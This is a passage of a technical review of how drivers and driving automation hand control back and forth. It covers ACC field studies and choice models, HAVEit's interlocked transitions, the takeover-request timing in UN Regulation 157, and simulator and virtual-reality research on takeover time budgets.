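The 23 participants worked for BMW but had not helped develop the system, and six had never used ACC. Each drove a BMW 5 Series once, during the morning or evening peak in the summer of 2015. They tried out ACC on the first stretch of freeway and then drove another 35.5 km, using it as they saw fit. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about transitions of control.

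The car had full-range ACC, which works at speeds from 0 to 210 km/h. Many earlier systems did not work below about 30 km/h. The car's ACC could brake or accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and drivers could choose a time gap of 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.2 seconds. They could take back control by pressing the brake or the on–off button, which deactivated ACC, or by pressing the accelerator, which overruled ACC until they released the pedal. ACC then resumed with the same settings.

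Varotto and colleagues divided the drives into one-second observations and left out transitions within ten seconds of a lane change. They analysed 23,568 seconds in which ACC was active and its radar detected a vehicle ahead. Drivers deactivated ACC after 55 of these seconds, overruled it after 106, and did neither after the other 99.3%. Some drivers never overruled ACC, while one did so 26 times.

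### What makes a driver take over

In each second, the driver can leave ACC on, deactivate it or overrule it. Varotto and colleagues describe this choice with a logit model, which gives each option a score V that depends on the situation and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(option) = exp(V_option) / [exp(V_leave on) + exp(V_deactivate) + exp(V_overrule)]

The score for leaving ACC on is set to zero, so the other two scores measure how attractive deactivating or overruling it is by comparison. Each extra km/h of closing speed adds 0.106 to the score for deactivating. Closing on the vehicle ahead 10 km/h faster adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds of deactivating ACC rather than leaving it on by e^1.06, or about 2.9. The same change cuts the odds of overruling by about 44%.

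The model is "mixed" because it also gives each driver a personal constant, since some people take over more often than others in the same conditions. A driver whose constant is one standard deviation above average has about 2.4 times the average driver's odds of taking over. The model uses the same constant for both kinds of takeover because drivers who often deactivated ACC also tended to overrule it often.

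| Circumstance | Probability of deactivating | Probability of overruling |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle will cut in within 3 seconds | 5.8 times as high | No clear effect |
| A vehicle has recently cut in | No clear effect | 6.7 times as high |
| An exit is less than 1,600 m ahead | 6.9 times as high | No clear effect |
| The car is near an on-ramp or between two close ramps | 1.7 times as high | 1.7 times as high |
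| The car is closing on a slower vehicle | Higher | Lower |
| The driver switched ACC on only seconds ago | Slightly higher | Much higher |
| The car is going faster than the set speed | Higher | Higher |

These multiples are large partly because the starting probabilities are tiny. Even when a vehicle is about to cut in, the probability that the driver leaves ACC on in that second falls by only about 0.2%.

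Overruling looks mostly discretionary. In 48.1% of cases, drivers overruled ACC within seven seconds of switching it on, and in 76.1% the car was slowing down. ACC was probably handling the traffic but slowing the car more than the driver wanted.

The result for expected cut-ins needs more caution. The car could not record what drivers expected, so the researchers assumed that drivers perfectly predicted which vehicles would cut in during the next three seconds. A driver who braked for a cut-in that never came therefore counts as not having expected one. Braking may also open a gap that another car then moves into, in which case the takeover would have caused the cut-in.

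### How much risk drivers accept

A driver who dislikes what ACC is doing can change its set speed instead of taking over. *Continuous-discrete choices of control transitions and speed regulations* (Varotto, Farah and colleagues, 2018) adds this option in a second model of the same drives. The model is based on Risk Allostasis Theory. *Modelling decisions of control transitions and target speed regulations* (Varotto, Farah and colleagues) applies the theory to ACC, proposing that drivers leave the system alone as long as the risk and difficulty they feel stay within an acceptable range.

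The model first estimates the driver's feeling of risk from the time gap, the relative speed and acceleration of the vehicle ahead, and any imminent cut-ins. If the estimate exceeds the highest level the driver accepts, the driver either deactivates ACC or lowers its set speed. If it is below the lowest level, the driver overrules ACC or raises the set speed. Drivers who felt too much risk were more likely to deactivate ACC than to adjust it when they were near an on-ramp or about to leave the freeway. Drivers with a patient and careful style accepted a narrower range of risk.

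The upper limit resembles Goodrich and Boer's boundary for a skill that is good enough, so by their definition a driver who crosses it must make some change, though not necessarily a transition of control. If lowering the set speed is enough, taking over is still discretionary.

### Speed and distance after a takeover

In *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions*, Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2020) used the Munich recordings to measure what drivers do after taking back control. This time they included lane changes and moments with no vehicle ahead, which gave them 119 deactivations and 207 cases of overruling. They tracked the car's average speed each second until it stopped changing significantly.

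| Traffic | Speed change after deactivating | Speed change after overruling |
|---|---|---|
| Light | −20.2 km/h in 8 seconds | +3.9 km/h in 5 seconds |
| Medium | −19.0 km/h in 9 seconds | +1.2 km/h in 3 seconds |
| Dense | −10.5 km/h in 4 seconds | +6.5 km/h in 5 seconds |

After a deactivation in dense traffic, the average distance to the vehicle ahead shrank from 22.8 to 17.6 m within two seconds. The average deceleration peaked at 1.0 to 1.2 m/s², about a third of the maximum ACC could apply, so drivers typically did not brake harder than ACC could have. The average may hide a few emergencies, though, and ACC had limitations other than braking power, such as not responding to stationary objects.

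The researchers looked more closely at two drivers, who both braked much harder just after deactivating ACC than they did later, when driving manually in similar conditions. One driver's deceleration averaged 1.15 m/s² just after deactivation and 0.18 m/s² later, and the other's averaged 0.72 and 0.20 m/s². Varotto and colleagues interpret such braking as an attempt to reduce the feeling of risk. But drivers used the brake pedal for 100 of the 119 deactivations, so most of these periods began with braking, which must account for some of the difference.

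### What earlier field tests found

Tests of older ACC systems, which did not work at low speeds, also suggest that few takeovers are emergencies. Viti, Hoogendoorn and colleagues (2008), in *Driving behavior interaction with ACC*, analysed a Dutch field test from 2006. According to Varotto and colleagues, drivers in that test braked hard in only 5–10% of deactivations, braked lightly in 65–70%, and did not brake in 20–25%.

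In *Driver behavior analysis during ACC activation and deactivation*, Pauwelussen and Feenstra (2010) found that drivers got closer to the vehicle ahead after braking to switch ACC off. Varotto and colleagues report that the average time headway fell from 1.79 to 1.40 seconds. At least some of these drivers were evidently willing to accept a shorter gap than ACC had kept.

Xiong and Boyle (2012) examined moments when ACC slowed the car by itself and asked whether the driver braked too. According to Varotto and colleagues, the study found that drivers did so in 56% of near-crashes, 42% of less serious conflicts and 7% of low-risk situations. Drivers were therefore more likely to take over when the danger was greater. In the other 44% of near-crashes, the driver did not brake and no crash followed, so ACC's braking was apparently enough.

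These percentages are compatible with the Dutch finding that most takeovers are undramatic, because low-risk situations are much more common than near-crashes. If ACC slowed the car in 1,000 low-risk situations and 10 near-crashes, drivers would brake in about 70 of the low-risk situations and 6 of the near-crashes.

Pereira and colleagues (2015) recorded why drivers deactivated full-range adaptive cruise control. In 51% of cases drivers were leaving the freeway, and in 22% the vehicle ahead changed lanes or another vehicle cut in. Drivers were approaching a moving vehicle in 13% of cases and changing lanes themselves in another 13%.

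Transitions made to leave the freeway are hard to classify as mandatory or discretionary. With no vehicle ahead, cruise control holds the set speed, which may be far too fast for an exit ramp. If so, the transition is mandatory under the definition based on ability, even though the driver plans it well in advance and brakes gently. How often these transitions happen depends on the route. The Munich drivers had to leave the freeway at the end of every segment, so the strong effect of exits in that experiment partly reflects the researchers' choice of route.

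### Who starts transitions

It is easier to record who started a transition than to judge whether it was necessary. In the whole Munich experiment, Varotto and colleagues found 378 transitions to manual control. Drivers started 326 of them (86%) and ACC started 52. ACC switched itself off 42 times because the car had stood still for more than three seconds, and eight times because of an unexpected failure. It prompted the driver to take over only twice, both times because another car had cut in and ACC could not brake hard enough.

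Lu and colleagues would classify all 52 cases as mandatory, but the standstill cases follow from a rule built into the system, while the other ten involve a loss of ability. Varotto and colleagues also warn that the number of failures in their research car is not representative of production cars.

More recent data cover cars that steer as well as control their speed while the driver supervises. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of everyday driving and identified 1,793 takeovers by 150 drivers. Drivers started 92.5% of them. But five drivers account for 31% of the driving time, and nearly all the transitions come from one combination of driver-assistance software and factory ACC.

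Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, assembled a larger set of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. About 60% accompanied a turn, a lane change or a stop for something like a red light. Like the exits in Pereira's study, many of these are calm takeovers at points where the automation cannot do what the driver's route requires, so the share of transitions that drivers start is a poor estimate of the share that are discretionary.

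### Can an observer tell the two kinds apart?

After removing planned manoeuvres and unclear cases, Wang and Zhou were left with 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation disengaged. But the typical interval between the two was only 0.08 seconds, and it depends partly on how each system processes the driver's input. The order of events also does not show what would have happened if the driver had waited.

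A calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a car with ACC is 60 m behind a slower vehicle and closing at 15 m/s. Wang and Zhou use a standard formula for the steady deceleration that would just prevent a collision if the vehicle ahead held its speed, where Δv is the closing speed and d is the distance:

a = Δv² / (2d) = 15² / (2 × 60) ≈ 1.9 m/s²

An ACC that can brake at up to 3 m/s², like the one in Munich, can still handle this. If it does nothing for another 1.5 seconds, the distance shrinks to 37.5 m and the required deceleration reaches 3 m/s². If it brakes any later, it cannot prevent the collision by itself.

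When a driver brakes gently at 60 m, before any danger is obvious, the transition is discretionary by Flemisch's definition if ACC was about to brake, but mandatory if ACC had not detected the vehicle. The recorded braking could be identical in both cases. Because mandatory transitions can involve gentle braking, the 5–10% of hard braking in the Dutch test is not an upper limit on them. It is not a lower limit either, because some drivers brake harder than they need to.

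Detection problems may not be rare in critical situations. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, including 323 in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. In about 30% of these 323, that vehicle was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. But the recordings do not show which vehicle the manufacturers' systems had selected to follow, so the researchers could not tell whether the automation itself had missed the vehicle ahead.

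They also tested whether drivers take over when automation behaves differently from a person. They used 822 takeovers to fit a model of how people brake after regaining control, then applied it to the period before takeovers, simulating one second of human driving from the car's actual position and speed. They compared actual and simulated driving using "looming", which equals the inverse time to collision in Goodrich and Boer's model when the gap is closing. The odds of a disengagement in the next quarter-second were about 20% higher for each 0.01 per second by which actual looming exceeded the simulated value. For example, looming increases by 0.01 per second when the time to collision falls from 10 to 9.1 seconds.

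This fits Goodrich and Boer's idea that drivers prefer a controller that behaves as they would, although the new measure only slightly improved predictions of disengagement. It also leaves open whether these transitions are mandatory or discretionary, since automation that brakes later than a person may still brake in time.

Asking drivers can fill part of the gap. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a study of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, notes that most research has relied on vehicle data rather than users' accounts. *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* surveyed people who use partial automation and found that 76% disengage it when they do not trust it and 68% when driving is fun. Disengaging for fun is plainly discretionary, while disengaging out of distrust could be mandatory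 or discretionary, depending on whether the distrust is justified. Only 22% disengage it when they notice they are getting sleepy, so many drivers seem to keep the automation on when their own ability is declining.

### How traffic simulations encode the difference

Traffic engineers need to represent these transitions to predict how ACC affects congestion. In a simulation, they also have to specify exactly what makes a transition mandatory. Ladino, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Platform Simulation Architecture with application to truck platooning impact assessment*, do this for trucks that follow each other in automated convoys. At every time step, their model decides whether a human or the automation will control the truck:

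1. The model checks for events that require a decision. It does this separately for the driver and the system, then applies a priority rule to the two results.
2. If no mandatory decision is due, the driver may still switch the automation on or off. The model treats this as a random event.
3. The model delays the change to allow for the driver's reaction time, and keeps the automation off for a minimum period after the driver takes over.

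Earlier simulations used fixed rules without a random element. In the MIXIC model from 1997, as Varotto and colleagues describe it, drivers switch ACC off when they have to brake hard, approach a much slower vehicle or change lanes. Klunder, Li and Minderhoud later added switching ACC on and off to another simulator in *Traffic flow impacts of adaptive cruise control deactivation and (Re)activation* (2009). In that simulator, ACC switches itself off when the desired speed is outside 30–160 km/h or the desired acceleration is outside ±3 m/s². Drivers switch it off when the acceleration they want differs from ACC's by more than 3.5 m/s² and the vehicle ahead in the left lane is more than 3 m/s faster than they are. Varotto and colleagues object that such rules make every driver respond identically in the same situation, whereas the Munich drivers responded differently from one another.

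Random draws allow for some of that variation. The Munich average of 55 deactivations in 23,568 seconds implies a probability of about 13% that a driver following another vehicle will deactivate ACC within a minute. But a simulator that applied this rate everywhere could get the total number of takeovers right and their locations wrong, because drivers deactivate ACC more often near ramps, where merging traffic already disturbs the flow. Making the rate depend on the situation, as Varotto's models do, would address this.

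Unlike road data, simulation lets an engineer rerun the same traffic without the random takeover and see whether a mandatory one would have followed a few seconds later.

### Designing for discretionary transitions

Drivers need to be able to overrule ACC easily, since they often want to do so only briefly. In Munich, they used the accelerator for 207 of the 326 transitions they started. This was the least demanding method because ACC resumed by itself when they released the pedal. But a driver resting a foot on the accelerator may not realise that ACC has stopped controlling the gap, so the display should make this clear.

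Better ACC settings could make some takeovers unnecessary. Citing Goodrich and Boer's work on human-like control, Varotto and colleagues suggest that ACC should slow down in situations where drivers tend to deactivate it and speed up where they tend to overrule it, as long as this is safe and comfortable. In her doctoral thesis, *Driver Behaviour during Control Transitions between Adaptive Cruise Control and Manual Driving*, Varotto (2018) proposes using her model to forecast how drivers would respond to such a system.

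Such a system could respond to general patterns, such as drivers' dislike of strong deceleration just after they switch ACC on, but it could not reliably predict individual takeovers. When Wang and colleagues withheld the driver's pedal and steering inputs and stopped the recording at least a second before the driver acted, their best model scored 0.070 on a measure where guessing would score 0.035. With those inputs included, the best score was 0.514, compared with 0.120 for guessing, largely because the inputs showed takeovers already under way.

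Personal settings look more promising for predicting when a driver will switch the automation on than for detecting takeovers. Data from the same driver's earlier trips raised the score for predicting switch-ons by about 0.2, to roughly 0.46, but raised the score for detecting takeovers by only about 0.05.

Matching drivers' preferences can also conflict with safety. If drivers overrule ACC because they want to follow more closely, an ACC that satisfied them would keep a shorter gap and leave less time for a mandatory transition.

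The danger can continue after a driver takes over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou therefore argue that collision-avoidance systems should keep assessing the situation while the driver's braking takes effect. Drivers can then switch ACC off whenever they like and still get help if they brake too weakly.

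## Takeover requests in cars that drive themselves part of the time

A driver who uses ACC still has to watch the road, so the driver can initiate most takeovers. Drivers can no longer be relied on to do this when a car steers and controls its speed well enough for them to look away. The Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026) explains the usual scale for such cars, from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car can keep its lane and brake at the same time, but the driver must stay attentive. At Level 3, drivers may turn away from the traffic in certain situations, provided they can take over when the car issues a takeover request with enough notice.

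A driver who is reading the news will not notice that the lane markings have disappeared, so the car has to detect its own limits and ask the driver to take over. With adaptive cruise control (ACC), the driver would have started this transition.

### When the car could act and when it could only propose

The European HAVEit project developed rules for transitions of control around 2010. Its cars had three modes. In the lowest, the driver did most of the driving with some assistance. The middle mode was adaptive cruise control (ACC), and in the highest, the automation did most of the driving. Drivers could switch freely between the available modes, but the car could start a transition itself only in the situations below.

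| Situation | Control moves towards | Designers' reason |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings exceed what the automation can handle | The driver | The automation is losing ability |
| The car detects that the driver is drowsy or distracted | The driver | Responsibility |
| The car has to brake in an emergency | The automation | The driver cannot react well enough |
| The driver ignores a takeover request, even after louder alarms | The automation | Nobody else is taking control |

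In every other case the car could propose a different mode but not switch to it, even if its software rated the automation's driving as better than the driver's. Under these rules, the car had the authority to start mandatory transitions, while discretionary ones needed the driver's decision.

The drowsiness rule fits less well. A drowsy driver has lost ability and the automation has not, yet the rule moves control towards the driver. HAVEit's designers justified this on the grounds of responsibility, presumably because the driver still had a part in the driving in the highest mode. The transition is hard to call mandatory under the definition based on ability, since the actor in control can still cope, but it is mandatory in Lu and colleagues' sense because a rule requires it. If the driver is too sleepy to respond, the last rule in the table applies and the automation keeps control.

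### Why the car must not let go first

A transition can go wrong when the driver's understanding of who is in control does not match the record in the car's software. If the driver thinks that the car is steering, but the software has registered the driver as steering, nobody is steering. HAVEit's designers called this a control deficit. In the opposite case, a control surplus, the driver thinks that they are steering, the software has registered the car as steering, and both turn the wheel.

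The designers considered a deficit of control more dangerous than a surplus, because a car without sufficient control may crash. A surplus of control mainly annoys the driver, who feels the car resisting them. An explicit transition that gives the driver more control resolves this fairly easily. The driver and the car could still cause an accident by steering in different directions, but both are at least steering to stay on the road.

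To prevent deficits, HAVEit used what its designers called interlocked transitions. The actor that starts a transition treats it as complete only when there is clear information that the other actor has accepted it. When the car called the driver back, the process ran as follows:

1. The car recognised that it would soon reach a limit and told the driver to prepare, while it was still able to drive.
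2. It kept driving and waited for signs that the driver had taken over. These were hands on the steering wheel, force on the wheel or a pedal, or a press of the button for a lower level of automation.
3. It withdrew once it had detected these signs.
4. If the signs did not come in time, it carried out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which meant stopping safely and staying put until the driver took over.

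The alternative to a takeover request is a silent loss of control, in which one actor stops driving without checking whether another has taken over. An explicit request can make the same loss of ability harmless, because the car makes the request while it can still cope. Requests only help with limits that the car can foresee, not with failures that it does not detect.

Drivers can also give up control without checking that the automation has taken over. A driver might press the button for the highest mode and immediately reach for a phone, without realising that the automation cannot accept control on this stretch of road. Interlocking requires the driver, as well as the automation, to get confirmation before giving up control.

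The project tested these transitions in simulators and vehicles. Drivers understood and accepted transitions that the car started because the driver was drowsy or distracted. They also understood every method tested for taking over with the pedals or steering wheel, although some methods were closer to what they expected. A hand on the wheel is still an uncertain sign that the driver is ready to take over, because a driver can hold the wheel without having understood the traffic.

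### What UN Regulation 157 requires

International rules have since adopted much of this approach. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which keep a car in its lane and control its speed for extended periods without input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h. The current version allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes to reach a safer stopping place.

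This text has been in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, includes four supplements adopted up to June 2025. They cover topics such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference, and none of the summaries mentions the timing of takeover requests.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". Without a severe failure, it proceeds like this:

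| Time since the request began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both, and stop films and other entertainment on its own displays |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning and include one that the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Start a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| End of the manoeuvre | Stand still with the hazard lights on and switch the system off |

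The car keeps driving throughout the request. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless something such as an obstacle requires it to. During the minimum risk manoeuvre, it should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². Afterwards, the driver cannot switch the system on again until they restart the engine.

The timing of a takeover request depends on the reason for it. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, the car must make the request early enough that it can stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. For a failure or an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or braking, the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately.

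The regulation also requires a takeover request when the driver may be unable to respond to one. The car must monitor signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls, and at least two of them must have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise the car warns the driver immediately, then issues a takeover request if the warning lasts 15 seconds. If the seat belt is unfastened or the seat has been empty for more than a second, the car issues the request without this warning.

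As in HAVEit, the takeover request then goes to a driver who may be asleep. The car is still driving properly, but it no longer has a driver ready to take over if something goes wrong. If the request doesn't rouse the driver, the car stops.

### How drivers take over by choice

A driver who wants to drive can switch the system off, but the United Nations regulation requires a kind of interlock here too. The off switch must guard against accidental presses, for example by requiring a double press, and the car must ensure the driver is in control of the steering when the system switches off. Braking or accelerating also switches it off, but only if the driver is holding the wheel.

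The car issues a takeover request if the driver brakes firmly with their hands off the wheel or switches on the indicator. The request ends only when the driver takes over or the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre. Under this rule, a discretionary transition becomes mandatory within seconds.

The driver can answer a request by taking hold of the wheel, but the car must also confirm that they are attentive. It may check that they are looking at the road or the mirrors, or that their head points towards the driving task. This is stricter than HAVEit's test of hands and force, although a person can look at a road for some time before understanding what is happening on it.

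After the system switches off, the car must not automatically switch to a lesser mode that keeps steering or controlling speed. Otherwise, a driver could take the wheel and wrongly assume that the car was still keeping its distance, or the reverse. Emergency braking and similar safety systems stay on, and the car may phase out its steering assistance gradually.

HAVEit's drivers could by law override even emergency braking. Under Regulation 157, drivers can generally override the system too, but the car may weaken or ignore an input that would create an imminent risk of collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay switching off until the danger has passed. This brings authority closer to ability, but makes the assurance given to drivers less simple. The regulation's introduction still tells drivers that they can override the system at any time. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026)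 lists a British proposal from May 2026 to replace "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction.

### How far the car travels in ten seconds

At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 m every second. If it holds that speed, it travels 144 m before the warning has to escalate and 361 m before the minimum risk manoeuvre can begin. Braking from a speed v at a steady deceleration a takes a distance of

d = v² / (2a) = 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 m

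and about nine seconds. A request for a planned exit must therefore come at least 361 + 163 = 524 m before the exit, or about 19 seconds before the car would be standing still. At 60 km/h, the corresponding distance is only about 200 m. A car that slows down during the request needs less room, while one that brakes more gently at the end needs more.

Driver monitoring adds to these times. If a driver loses consciousness just after the car has confirmed that they are available, up to 30 seconds can pass before the car begins its warning. The warning then lasts 15 seconds, the takeover request 10 seconds and the braking 9 seconds. At 130 km/h, the car could take 64 seconds and about 2.1 km to stop.

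The regulation requires the automation to manage all situations while it is active, including failures, so it should be able to cope for a minute without a driver. It must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. If a fallen load blocks the lane 200 m ahead, a car at 130 km/h would reach it in 5.5 seconds, long before an unanswered request could lead to a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car therefore has to brake for the obstacle itself while it issues the takeover request.

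The ten seconds are therefore the minimum time the car must wait for the driver to respond, not a time budget in the strict sense, which is the time until the system can no longer handle the situation. In a severe failure, the true time budget may be much shorter. The regulation allows the system to fall short of its requirements in that case, and requires only that it aim for a safe transition back to the driver.

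### Level 3 cars in late 2026

The two German manufacturers that had sold Level 3 cars have largely stopped offering them. The Pforzheimer Zeitung reported in November 2026 that Mercedes-Benz had offered Level 3 in the S-Class and the electric EQS within very narrow limits, but the revised S-Class no longer has it. BMW dropped Level 3 from the updated 7 Series, probably because too few customers wanted a system that worked only at lower speeds. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* also describes both companies as leaving Level 3 for the time being.

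Mercedes and BMW are both turning to hands-free driving at Level 2. Mercedes plans to introduce a system in Germany and the United States from the end of 2026 that drives on motorways at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes by itself. BMW already lets drivers of its newest models take their hands off the wheel on selected motorways. In these cars the driver must still watch the road and be ready to intervene at any moment.

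The level of automation determines who has to start a mandatory transition. A Level 3 car must detect every situation in which the driver has to take over. In a hands-free Level 2 car, the driver must notice these situations, as Goodrich and Boer's ACC user must, but has much less to do than that user while waiting for them.

Fully driverless cars avoid the problem of takeover requests because they have no driver to call on. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for such cars in June 2026.

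### How much time drivers need

Research on time budgets often starts from an experiment, published by Christian Gold and colleagues in 2013, on how long it takes "to get the driver back into the loop". Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, credit it with the widely cited seven-second budget, which many later experiments adopted. They also report that Mercedes gave drivers ten seconds.

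Takeover times vary widely, which a single figure would hide. According to Liang and colleagues, a 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues covered 129 studies and found 520 takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most were towards the lower end, with a long tail of slow ones. With only about four values per study, these are presumably averages for groups of drivers, so times for individuals must vary even more. Another analysis, of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, found times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

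These are the times drivers took, which may be longer than they needed. A driver who sees no danger can finish a sentence before putting the phone away. A quick grab at the steering wheel also does not mean that the driver is ready to steer around an obstacle.

For this reason, Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first conscious action on the controls. The remaining time is the buffer, which consists of a safety buffer, which the driver uses to complete the manoeuvre, and a comfort buffer, which is the time left after that. For example, a car might make a request seven seconds before it would reach an obstacle. If the driver takes hold of the wheel 2.5 seconds after the request and finishes changing lanes 5 seconds after it, the safety buffer is 2.5 seconds and the comfort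 buffer is 2.

Fifty-seven people took part in a driving simulator experiment in Delft. The car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while the participant did a memory task, pressing a button whenever a blue box appeared in the same position as before, or as one or two steps earlier. At an unpredictable moment the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" The driver then had to change lanes to get past a collision seven seconds, or about 194 m, ahead. Each person did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of difficulty in the memory task.

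No drivers crashed, but in denser traffic they braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. They also felt less safe and more pressed for time. A harder memory task brought drivers closer to a collision and made them feel less safe, but it had no clear effect on how hard they braked or how sharply they steered.

Every driver had seven seconds, so the buffer was seven seconds minus the takeover time. Takeovers with a buffer of five to six seconds went best, which Liang and colleagues take to suggest that buffers of that length are about right and that longer ones would add little. But the drivers with these buffers had taken over within one to two seconds, and they may have done well because they were alert or skilled. Giving a slow driver a longer buffer might not have the same effect.

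The drivers' own wishes are more informative. After each takeover they said how much more or less time they would have liked, and most wanted more than seven seconds. Liang and colleagues fitted a line to the typical answers of drivers with different takeover times:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14

A driver who takes two seconds to respond would like about 7.9 seconds in total, and one who takes five would like about 10.4. By this formula, the regulation's ten seconds would satisfy drivers who respond within about 4.5 seconds.

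Liang and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive time budget. The car would predict the driver's takeover time, then add 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is more. On average, this came 13% closer to what drivers wanted than the fixed seven seconds did. But most drivers wanted more time, so a longer fixed budget might have achieved some of that gain, and the researchers did not test one. The rule can also give a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one at 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40.

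None of the participants experienced an adaptive time budget, and the idea only works if the car identifies the problem well in advance. When another car suddenly cuts in, the automation cannot control how much time the driver gets. Liang and colleagues accept this and intend their method for non-urgent situations.

Giving drivers more time can also do harm, because they may treat a very early request as a false alarm or go back to what they were doing. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues review, drivers could choose margins of three to six seconds after taking over, and they liked four seconds best. In another, the car warned drivers first to prepare and then to act. They preferred seven seconds between the two warnings, and paid more attention to their other task when the gap was nine seconds.

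### Comparing requested and voluntary takeovers

Nearly all of this research concerns takeovers that the car requests. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) directly compares these mandatory takeovers with discretionary ones, in which drivers take control when they choose to. The study analysed 304 takeover attempts by 104 people who wore virtual-reality headsets. In the mandatory takeovers, the car requested help because of trouble on the road ahead.

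Some participants experienced only one kind and others a mixture. The researchers varied the weather, the lighting, the traffic and whether participants had another task, then measured the first four seconds after each transition. The table compares first takeovers. A higher instability index means less steady driving.

| Average over the first four seconds | Discretionary | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|
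| Speed | 23.7 m/s (85 km/h) | 21.0 m/s (76 km/h) |
| Acceleration | −0.50 m/s² | −0.94 m/s² |
| Variation in speed | 1.02 m/s | 2.58 m/s |
| Instability in speed control | 0.84 | 1.45 |
| Instability in steering | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Drivers who took over by choice clearly drove more smoothly than those who had to, but choice may not be the reason. The mandatory takeovers also involved a hazard that drivers had to avoid, and somebody driving manually would have braked and steered more there too. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare voluntary and requested takeovers on the same empty road.

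Discretionary takeovers also became steadier with practice. Instability in speed control fell from 0.84 at the first takeover to 0.68 at the second and 0.59 at later ones. However, these figures include only 37 second takeovers and 14 later ones, and drivers who chose to switch back and forth may have differed from the rest.

Ansar and Farooq conclude that behaviour varied more in discretionary takeovers, but their measurements are mixed. Speed and both instability indices varied more between drivers in mandatory takeovers, and only jerk, which is how abruptly the car's acceleration changes, varied more in discretionary ones.

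Participants rated their workload in a questionnaire after each drive, and the difference between mandatory and discretionary takeovers was surprisingly small. Those who experienced both kinds found the discretionary ones only slightly easier, and typical ratings were almost identical between the groups that experienced just one kind. Deciding when to take over may itself require some effort. Participants who had ridden in an automated shuttle reported less workload in discretionary takeovers but more in mandatory ones, so familiarity with automation does not seem to make an unexpected request less demanding.

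Response times in mandatory and discretionary takeovers are also hard to compare, because they are measured from the takeover request and a discretionary takeover has none. For mandatory takeovers, Ansar and Farooq found an average response time of 2.63 seconds. They multiplied this by 1.35 because participants knew that a request was coming, and counted responses slower than the resulting 3.55 seconds as unsafe. Since this threshold is based on the average response, it doesn't show how slow a driver can be before crashes begin.

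Some transitions fall between mandatory and discretionary. For example, a car can request a takeover but let the driver choose when to make it. Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, studied such "driver-paced" transitions and compared drivers' steering and lane position afterwards with ordinary manual driving. In the thesis's trials, a computer-generated voice asked drivers to "please resume control". Liang's comfort buffer also lets drivers choose when to make a required takeover, but only within a few seconds.

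### Why drivers hand over control in the first place

Most requested takeovers follow an earlier discretionary transition, in which the driver switched the automation on. *Driver Heterogeneity in Willingness to Give Control to Conditional Automation* (Ansar, Alsaleh and Farooq, 2023) studied that decision in virtual reality. The 68 participants completed 172 drives of about five minutes each and chose to hand control to the automation in 129 of them (75%).

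| Condition | Share of drives in which the driver handed over control |
|---|---|
| With another task to do | 82% |
| Without another task | 68% |
| Night | 78% |
| Day | 73% |
| Clear weather | 79% |
| Rain | 73% |

The other tasks were reading a virtual newspaper and playing a maze game on a virtual phone. Drivers handed control to the car in 40 of 43 drives at night with one of these tasks, but in only 12 of 22 drives in rain and light traffic without one. These groups are small, and a few minutes in a headset carry no real danger, so the results are weak evidence of how often people would use such a system on a motorway.

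The pattern still fits Goodrich and Boer's view that people start task automation largely for comfort, although the lower share in rain suggests that some drivers also considered how well the automation would work.

Drivers are most willing to hand over control when they want to do something else, and that activity can make it harder to take control back if a mandatory transition follows. Liang's participants came closer to a collision when their memory task was more demanding. Ansar and Farooq also found signs that a second task slowed responses to a takeover request, although the effect was not statistically reliable in the simpler of their two models.

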